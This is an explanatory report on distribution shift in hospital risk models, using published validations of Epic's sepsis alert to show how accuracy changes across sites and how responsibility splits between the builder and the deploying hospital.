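# Who answers for distribution shift when one firm builds a model and another deploys it

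## What distribution shift is and why two firms can each blame the other

A predictive model is a program that takes facts about a case and estimates how likely an outcome is. Hospitals use such models to estimate which inpatients will deteriorate, which will return after discharge, and which are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers fit a model to past records that include the outcome, then test it on other records. The test measures how well the model performs on patients like those in the records. The same model, unchanged, can perform worse at a hospital with different patients, equipment or record-keeping habits. Statisticians call this difference in the data "distribution shift", or sometimes "dataset shift" or "domain shift".

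If the hospital had built the model itself, it would have nobody else to blame, but most hospitals buy models from other firms. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the US government, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models linked to their electronic health records in 2024. Of those users, 80% had models from the company that supplies their record system, 52% had models from other outside developers, and half had built some of their own. So two firms are usually involved. The builder trains and supplies the model (EU law calls it the "provider" or "manufacturer"), and the deployer uses the model in its own work.

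### What each party can see

The builder holds the training data, the model's internal parameters and the test results, but it does not normally see the buyer's patients. Some information flows back after a sale. The endoscope maker Olympus points to the device logs and complaints that manufacturers already collect, according to *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. But a log can show that an alert fired without showing whether the patient turned out to have sepsis, which is in the hospital's records. The EU's AI Act requires builders to monitor their high-risk systems after sale, but *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* criticises the Act for relying too heavily on deployers to report the data.

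The deployer, by contrast, has the local records and the outcomes, and someone on its staff knows when the laboratory replaced an analyser or the emergency department changed its triage rules. But it often cannot inspect the model. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) says that the "black box" nature of many systems makes it harder for hospitals to find flaws in them.

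A clinician sees one patient and one score. Most of the clinicians and experts interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to compare their patient with the population behind the model, especially where nobody had validated the model locally. The patient sees the least and may not know that a model was used. Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* reports Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen's view that the obstacles for patients trying to show fault include limited access to information about how these systems work.

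Confidentiality widens the gap between the firms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for how little a firm can see of a supply chain beyond its own contractual partners. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that firms in a supply chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. It adds that some risks come from the interaction of several firms' work and do not appear until someone uses the product. Distribution shift is one of these risks because it is a difference between two bodies of data, and each firm holds only one of them.

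### Three kinds of shift

Write *x* for the inputs to the model (age, temperature, blood pressure, laboratory results) and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 for a patient who has sepsis and *y* = 0 for one who does not. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between the builder's test sites and the deployer's site:

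P_test(*x*, *y*) ≠ P_site(*x*, *y*)

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines the term in the same way and gives the move of a model to another site as an instance. The definition leaves open what has changed. To find out, one can split the joint distribution into factors, and there are two ways to do it:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*)

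The vertical bar means "given". The two products are always equal, but they are convenient in different cases. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) is the convenient form when the inputs cause the outcome, and P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*) is the convenient form when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(*x*) while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that developers train on younger patients and a hospital uses on older ones. An 80-year-old with given vital signs has the same risk in the training data as at the hospital, but the hospital has more 80-year-olds, and the model may have learned little about them.

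**Prevalence shift** is a change in P(*y*) while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, sepsis might be rarer at the new hospital, but patients with and without it look the same as their counterparts at the test sites.

**Concept shift** means that the same inputs come to indicate a different risk. COVID-19 changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis at one US hospital. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, according to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, and the hospital had to retire the algorithm.

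Prevalence shift and concept shift overlap, which causes confusion. If sepsis becomes rarer, the risk for any given set of inputs falls too, so a prevalence shift also changes P(*y* | *x*). The term concept shift is more useful for a change that prevalence alone cannot explain. For diseases that cause their symptoms, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) draws this distinction by defining concept shift as a change in P(*x* | *y*) with P(*y*) fixed.

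Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare, several components shift at once more often than not. They open with a fictional sepsis model that shows how little the statistics alone reveal. The model fails at a second hospital. Investigators find that the inputs differ there and apply the usual remedy for covariate shift, giving more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones. It hardly helps. Then someone notices that the two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy was to calibrate the measurements. Before anyone looked at the monitors, the hospital could complain that the builder had tested on too narrow a population, the builder could answer that the hospital was feeding the model bad readings, and the fall in accuracy would be consistent with both claims.

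### How to measure performance

A model of this kind returns a score, usually a probability. The hospital or the builder sets a threshold, and the software raises an alert when the score exceeds it. Five measures describe the result:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the model flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of alerts that are true cases.
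- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It does not depend on any one threshold.
- **Calibration** is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of the patients whom the model puts at 10%, one in ten should have the outcome.

These measures respond differently to different shifts. Sensitivity is calculated only from cases and specificity only from non-cases, so a change in the ratio of cases to non-cases affects neither of them, nor AUROC. Calibration depends on how likely the outcome is given the inputs. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) uses these facts to show that a pure prevalence shift preserves AUROC but worsens calibration, while a pure covariate shift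 preserves the calibration of a well-calibrated model but usually changes its AUROC. Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As he expected, AUROC varied more for models that predict a future event than for models that diagnose a present disease, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, so the evidence for this difference is weak. A sepsis alert does not fit neatly into either type, because some of its inputs, such as age and recent surgery, precede the infection, while others, such as fever and falling blood pressure, follow it. Moving the alert to a new site can therefore affect both AUROC and calibration.

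PPV is the measure that a nurse experiences, and it depends directly on prevalence. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *π*,

PPV = *sπ* / [*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)]

The numerator counts true alerts and the second term of the denominator counts false ones.

### A sepsis alert at a new hospital

In an invented case, a builder tests a sepsis alert at hospitals where 6% of encounters (single visits or stays) involve sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the alert has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The builder then sells it to a hospital where 2% of encounters involve sepsis and nothing else differs.

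| Per 10,000 encounters | Test sites (6% prevalence) | Buyer's hospital (2% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 600 | 200 |
| True alerts | 360 | 120 |
| Missed cases | 240 | 80 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,400 | 9,800 |
| False alerts | 940 | 980 |
| All alerts | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| PPV | 28% | 11% |

The hospital has 1,500 encounters a month, so it gets about 165 alerts, of which 18 are true and 147 false. The alert misses 12 of the month's 30 cases. Staff who had read the test results would expect more than one in four alerts to be true, but only about one in nine is.

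A drop this large is not unusual. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* makes the same projection for a blood-cancer model with 88.5% sensitivity and 93.9% specificity. PPV was 93% among the study's patients, 48.1% of whom had the disease. It would be 43% at 5% prevalence, which is typical of a general haematology clinic, and about 13% at 1% prevalence.

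Both calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that they can vary with prevalence when the population differs. A hospital with fewer sepsis cases may also have milder ones, which are harder to catch, so the alert could miss a larger share of cases there than in the invented example.

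The scores need correcting too. Suppose the model gives a patient a 30% risk of sepsis, which would have been accurate at the test sites. Moving from 6% to 2% prevalence multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 0.32, so the patient's true risk at the new hospital is about 12%. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends making this adjustment with Bayes' rule, which doesn't require a new model. It does require the prevalence in the builder's data and the prevalence at the site, and someone has to bring the two numbers together. The adjustment also leaves the patients ranked in the same order, so the hospital can cut false alerts only by raising the alert threshold for everyone, and it will then miss more of its 30 cases.

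### How each firm makes its case

If the hospital complains, each side can truthfully blame the other. The builder can say that the alert has the 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity promised in the documents, and that the hospital was best placed to know how common sepsis is on its own wards. The hospital can say that it bought an alert that was right 28% of the time and received one that is right 11% of the time, and that the builder understood far better than any buyer how that figure depends on prevalence.

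In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe a general pattern in which the downstream firm traces the problem to the supplier, the supplier traces it to the way the customer integrated the model, and neither can prove its case because records along the chain are poor. They call the result a "nobody's fault" environment. Cohen expects the same in court, where the parties "may point to one another as the party at fault", according to Health Tech World.

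Trade bodies have had this argument in public. In autumn 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked how it should monitor medical AI in use, and MedTech Dive reports that it received more than 100 comments. The American Hospital Association wrote that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell" and that many rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor them. The device makers' association AdvaMed said existing quality rules suffice. Another makers' group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, suggested that "locked" models, which do not change on their own after sale, may need no monitoring.

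The sepsis example contradicts that last suggestion. The model there is locked, and its PPV falls by more than half because the hospital is different. But the hospitals' position has problems too. A builder cannot compute PPV at a site without the site's outcomes. In its letter, the association also asks the FDA to exempt clinical decision support tools from the new standards, which would free some alerts inside health-record systems from the duty it wants to place on vendors. Individual clinicians can be less one-sided than their lobby. Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* generally wanted the vendor and healthcare provider to share the monitoring. One did not want vendors to "mark their own homework", and several thought the provider should do most of the monitoring.

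The United States has no settled rule for dividing this responsibility. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA, says it is unclear who must evaluate a tool's effects on health. Where the FDA reviews a product, the builder does the initial evaluation, which need not cover those effects in practice. Hospitals may want to do their own evaluations, but many lack both the money and the expertise. The survey by Chang and colleagues is more encouraging, since 82% of hospitals with predictive models said they had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy. But the hospitals were reporting on themselves, and 74% named more than one internal body as accountable for evaluation, so responsibility can be unclear within a hospital as well as between firms.

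### Preventing, repairing and paying

The firms disagree partly because the word "responsible" covers several duties. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish preventing a harm, halting it (recourse), correcting it (repair) and compensating for it (reparation). When a model fails at a new site, halting and correcting the harm form a single duty, so a firm might have to answer for three duties in all.

One duty is to prevent the failure. In the sepsis example, the builder could have published the expected PPV at several prevalences, and the hospital could have run the alert silently on its own patients before letting it interrupt anyone. Another duty is to detect and repair the failure. Only the hospital can count how many alerts were true, and it can usually switch the alert off. But only the builder can retrain the model, and the contract may determine who can change the threshold. A third duty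 is to pay if a patient dies because a nurse had learned to ignore an alert that was wrong eight times in nine. The contract and liability law determine who pays, which may be a firm that could have done little to prevent the death.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to allocate responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. If one firm had built and deployed the model, all four tests would point to that firm. Here they don't single out one party, because the builder and the hospital each have part of the knowledge and control. The builder knows how positive predictive value (PPV) varies with prevalence, but the hospital knows the prevalence. The builder controls the model's parameters, while the hospital controls whether the alert is on.

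## How hospital risk models performed at new sites

Much of the public evidence on bought risk models concerns one product, the Epic Sepsis Model. It is a sepsis alert in the software of Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022, and hundreds of hospitals have used one or the other. Researchers at several of those hospitals have compared the alert's accuracy with the figures Epic gives its customers, and version 1 usually did worse.

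Poor performance at a new hospital can come from distribution shift or from a design fault, a poor choice the builder made for all its customers. In version 1 of its sepsis model, for example, Epic used antibiotics as an input and took its sepsis cases from billing records. A hospital with unusual patients bears some responsibility for a shift, if only because it could have checked for one, but none for a design fault, which would also appear at the builder's own test sites.

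Comparisons in which only one thing changes can separate the effect of shift from the effect of the measurement method. Shift cannot explain a difference between two methods of measuring the same model at the same hospital. If the same model is measured the same way at two hospitals and the results differ, the cause must involve the patients or the way each hospital treats them and records their care.

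### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a score, here from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents.

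Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan, which was not one of the three health systems whose data Epic used to train it. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient either met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or had a relevant diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%, involved sepsis.

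The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so the alerts added little to what clinicians already did.

Epic's sepsis model came from three health systems and failed at a fourth. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, attributed what looks like distribution shift to a difference in what Epic and his team had measured. He did not think Epic had miscalculated. Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used clinical criteria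 and excluded scores that came after the clinician had acted.

Shift probably explains some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.76, but not all of it, and the billing records make its effect hard to separate from that of poor design. Singh pointed out that people bill differently across services and hospitals. A model that learns one hospital's billing habits is badly designed for predicting a disease, and those habits are likely to differ at the next hospital, so Epic's choice of outcome also made a later shift more likely.

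Epic disputed the study, arguing that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms, Healthcare Innovation reports. Epic also objected that the researchers had ignored the analysis and tuning a hospital has to do before deployment, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic, the builder, was blaming the deployer, and the argument is weak. Michigan's threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and no threshold could have changed the AUROC. Hospitals also could not adjust the weights of version 1, which Dutta, McMurry and colleagues describe as having static coefficients in *Performance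 of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Most of the tuning Epic had in mind could only have changed who received alerts and when.

### Scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis

The best evidence for a design fault comes from the same hospital. Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They defined sepsis by combining the CDC's criteria with those Medicare uses to judge hospitals. They calculated version 1's accuracy under three different rules for which scores to count.

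| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

"Signs of treatment" here means orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When scores produced after such an order were removed, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

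Statisticians call this problem label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain traces of the answer. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a culture and antibiotics, the orders enter the record and raise the score, so the score reflects what the doctor already suspects. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

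Distribution shift can't explain any of the fall from 0.87 to 0.47, because the hospital, the patients and the model are the same in every row. Leakage may not explain all of it either, since the record contains fewer results and orders early in a stay, which gives any model less to work with. But hospitals buy early-warning models for exactly that period. The top figure, 0.87, is above the range in Epic's documents. Depending on which scores they counted, researchers could have reported that version 1 did better at Michigan than Epic had promised, or that it was useless there.

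The division of responsibility for this fault is fairly clear. Only Epic could choose different inputs for the model. Michigan was able to find the leak in its own records, but only after years of use and with the help of a university's statisticians.

### Hospitals where version 1 did worse

Performance also varied with the mix of patients. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared version 1 across nine networked hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, several illnesses at once, or cancer. This is better evidence of shift than the first Michigan study provided, because one team assessed the same model at all nine hospitals. The researchers suggest that sepsis is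 harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill. A patient on chemotherapy, for example, may have a fever and abnormal blood counts without having sepsis.

In these nine hospitals, the places with less sepsis also had patients whom the model could rank more easily. Easier ranking raises the PPV, while lower prevalence reduces it, as in the previous section's hypothetical hospital, where a fall in prevalence alone cut the PPV from 28% to 11%. A buyer who knows only the local prevalence therefore cannot tell which effect will be larger.

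A Houston study shows how hard it is to assign a cause from a single site. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments during 2023. It used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. When only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert was counted, version 1 of the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

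The researchers attribute part of this to the patients, who were 59% Hispanic, 26% Black and mostly poor, and so probably unlike those in Epic's training data. This is plausible, but they don't compare the alert's accuracy between groups, and they also note that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis. The time window also had a large effect. When they counted sepsis at any point in the encounter, sensitivity rose to about 42% and PPV to 31% for the same patients and alerts. In a dispute over who was to blame, either Epic or a hospital could therefore accurately cite the paper to support its case.

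### The pandemic pause

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) presents this as an extreme case of dataset shift, in which the model raised spurious alerts because the link between fever and sepsis had changed. One co-author chaired the hospital committee that decided to switch the alerts off.

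Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of inpatients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

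These numbers correct the pandemic example that the previous section took from *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Total alerts across 24 hospitals rose 43%, while the number of inpatients fell. This study has no count of sepsis cases, so it can't show how many of the extra alerts were false.

The model need not have been wrong. The researchers point out that hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Cancellations could explain only part of the increase, however. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only to about 14%, and the daily total of alerts would have stayed at 953. The additional 410 alerts a day came from newly ill patients or from patients whose scores had gone up. Many of these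 patients may have had organs failing because of a virus, in which case the score was reasonable but the hospital's response, designed for bacterial sepsis, was wrong.

The model was trained on patients from 2013 to 2015, so Epic could hardly have planned for COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues treat the ability to assess and disable an alert quickly as the health system's responsibility. This worked at Michigan, where nurses complained of too many alerts and the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. The pause was not permanent, and Michigan was using version 1 for live alerts by the time it moved to version 2 in late 2024.

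### Version 2 at four health systems

In version 2, Epic replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. It trained the model to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of by billing codes. It also let each customer fine-tune the model on its own past patients' records.

The largest test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting at each one when version 2 of the model went live. The researchers used Sepsis-3 as the outcome and ignored scores that came after a patient met the criteria. To compare the sites fairly, they used the threshold at each one that caught 60% of cases.

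| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hospital | One academic centre | One academic centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
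| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Three of the four AUROCs are at or above the middle of the 0.83 to 0.86 range that Epic had reported from its own tests, so Epic's figure held up on this measure. The thresholds did not carry over, because the same score meant different things at the two sites even though each health system had fitted the model to its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. If Emory had copied Michigan's 14, it would have caught more than 60%, but with many more false alarms.

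Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were correct, did not follow prevalence either. MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis prevalence but a higher PPV than Michigan. This was because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. At Michigan's false positive rate, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 6% instead of 20%.

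Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that starts during a hospital stay. This suggestion agrees with what Lyons and colleagues found for version 1. The two systems with the highest AUROCs had more cases that began in the emergency department, and the two academic centres had sicker and more complicated patients. But with four sites and several differences between them, the data cannot show which difference mattered most.

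The researchers also ran version 1 silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Because the patients and the definition of sepsis were the same for both versions, the improvement must come from Epic's redesign, the fine-tuning, or both. All four systems fine-tuned version 2 before they switched it on, so the study cannot show how well the model works at a new site without fine-tuning.

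The evidence on leakage is clearer. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Version 1's had fallen by 0.15 in Kamran's comparable test. However, Sepsis-3 itself counts only patients who received a culture and antibiotics, and a live alert can prompt a doctor to order them. Even so, Epic appears to have fixed most of the leakage, which its customers could not fix themselves.

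### The blood-count rule

The accuracy figures for version 2 leave out some patients with sepsis. Epic had found in its own tests that scores varied widely in the first hour of a visit when complete blood count results were not yet available, and it advised customers to disregard those scores. The researchers followed this advice, so they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour but had no usable score because they lacked a blood count.

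The sensitivity figures exclude 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% at Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. A hospital that wants to know how many of its cases the alert will catch in time would count these as misses. Doing so lowers sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and about 54% at Emory.

The model depends on a blood count at every hospital, but hospitals differ in how fast they can draw blood and run the test. Responsibility is therefore split unusually clearly between Epic and the hospital. Epic built in this dependence, discovered the weakness and told its customers about it. Michigan could not have learned from Epic's tests that the model would miss three cases in ten there for this reason, because that number depends on Michigan's laboratory and on how soon its patients become septic. The hospital could have calculated the number from its own records before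 going live. It could also have tried to speed up the blood counts, which Epic could not have done by retraining the model.

### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in New England, from March to August 2024. The hospital system had trained the model locally on about 250,000 earlier encounters. The researchers compared the model's scores for 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a version of Medicare's quality-reporting definition, and 0.85 for the CDC's surveillance definition.

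All three results come from the same patients and the same scores. Changing only the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. A buyer who tests a model against one definition and compares the result with the builder's figure for another can therefore see a large shift where none exists, or miss a real one. When Dutta's team compared results for the same definition, they found no shortfall. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 for Sepsis-3 and a PPV of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity, and Mass General Brigham got 0.89 and 20%.

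The setting within a hospital affected performance even more than the definition of sepsis did. For predicting Sepsis-3 within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The difference comes from the mix of patients. Emergency patients range from people with sprained ankles to people in septic shock, so ranking them by risk is fairly easy. Ranking is harder in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings.

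An overall AUROC depends on how many patients with easily predicted outcomes the researchers include. In this study, 68% of patients went home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital through the emergency department. The mix of patients may also explain part of the difference in AUROC between the four health systems. The median stay was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth and about a day at Michigan and Oregon, which suggests that Emory and MetroHealth had far more short visits in their data.

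Version 2 also maintained its performance in most of the tests for leakage here. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when the researchers kept only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. That drop seems inconsistent with their conclusion that there was no significant degradation.

Sepsis-3 may be a poor target for an early warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset, at the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms. If the survey reflects practice, many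 of those alerts would arrive after a good clinician would have wanted to start antibiotics. This delay would result from the outcome Epic chose, so it would occur at any hospital.

### One score per stay or one score per hour

The studies above calculate each whole-stay AUROC from a single score per stay, usually the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can overstate a model's performance. The study used 31,951 hospitalizations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, from August to October 2024, and sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. Clinicians did not see the scores, and the hospitals had not adapted the model, so the study also provides some of the missing evidence about version 2 as Epic supplies it.

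The unadjusted model had an AUROC of 0.86 when measured per hospitalization. That is as good as Epic's own figures and within the range of the four systems that had fine-tuned the model. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

Measured per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. To see why the two results differ so much, suppose a patient develops sepsis 30 hours after arrival, and alerts fire at hours 5 and 12. The first method uses only the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so it ignores both false alarms. Every hour, the second method takes the highest score from the last two hours and checks whether it correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight. It counts the alerts at hours 5 and 12 as wrong,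 as the nurse who answered them would have. The first method's results also look better because patients without sepsis went home early. Their median stay was under five hours, against nearly seven days for patients with sepsis, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.

Other researchers got higher AUROCs per prediction, with 0.84 at Mass General Brigham for an eight-hour horizon and 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems for a twelve-hour horizon. Those systems had all fitted the model to their own patients, which may explain some of the difference. The method may also explain some of it. The Tufts team calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so the model's score didn't benefit from sepsis being most common soon after arrival. The PPV results differed much less. PPV was 3% to 5% at the four systems for the twelve-hour horizon, and a nurse at any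 of them would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden of alerts, but warn that it does not make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suspect that an early false alarm often silences the alert just before the patient becomes septic. Muting is the hospital's decision, so a hospital's own settings can make a moderately good model little better than guessing, even without distribution shift or a fault in Epic's model.

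### Models from other builders

Some models do perform well at new sites. Duke Health developed an alert called Sepsis Watch for its own hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Over 205,005 encounters in 2020 and 2021, the AUROC at the four sites ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. Performance did not visibly drop when the model moved from an academic centre to community hospitals, even during a pandemic.

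All four sites were emergency departments, where Epic's version 2 also does best, so the result does not show how well Sepsis Watch would work on Summa's wards. Good ranking again did not mean that most alerts would be true, and a buyer who saw only the AUROC would expect much better. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.18 and 0.25, close to the 0.24 of version 2 at Mass General Brigham.

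The problem of rare cases is more severe with children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compares 268,102 visits before the alert went live with 331,061 visits afterwards at two emergency departments of a large pediatric health system. Only 0.34% of the later visits involved sepsis. Even generously assuming that the alert had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 6% of its alerts would be correct at that prevalence.

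The model did worse than its vendor had reported. The researchers point to differences in local workflows, documentation habits and patients, all of which are forms of distribution shift. But they also measured performance differently, accounting for the threshold in use and when the alert actually fired. Some of the drop may therefore come from measuring the model as it is used in practice, and would appear at any hospital that measured it the same way.

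Care still improved in some respects. Children with sepsis received their first intravenous fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average and their first antibiotics 10 minutes sooner, though the second result was of borderline statistical significance. Mortality fell from 6% to 4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Because the study compares two periods, other changes in the departments may have helped, including the procedure that accompanied the alert, in which a nurse saw it and the team met at once to discuss the child. A drop in accuracy at a new site therefore doesn't prove that patients were harmed, since the hospital's response to the alert can make up for some of the model's shortcomings.

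### The pooled results for Epic's tools

Researchers at Northwell Health, a health system in New York, have combined the results of outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that their review covers 22 studies from January 2018 to August 2025, with 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. The average AUROC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for unplanned readmission, 0.76 for risk of death, and 0.79 for deterioration on the ward. A model that predicts missed appointments had an AUROC of 0.62.

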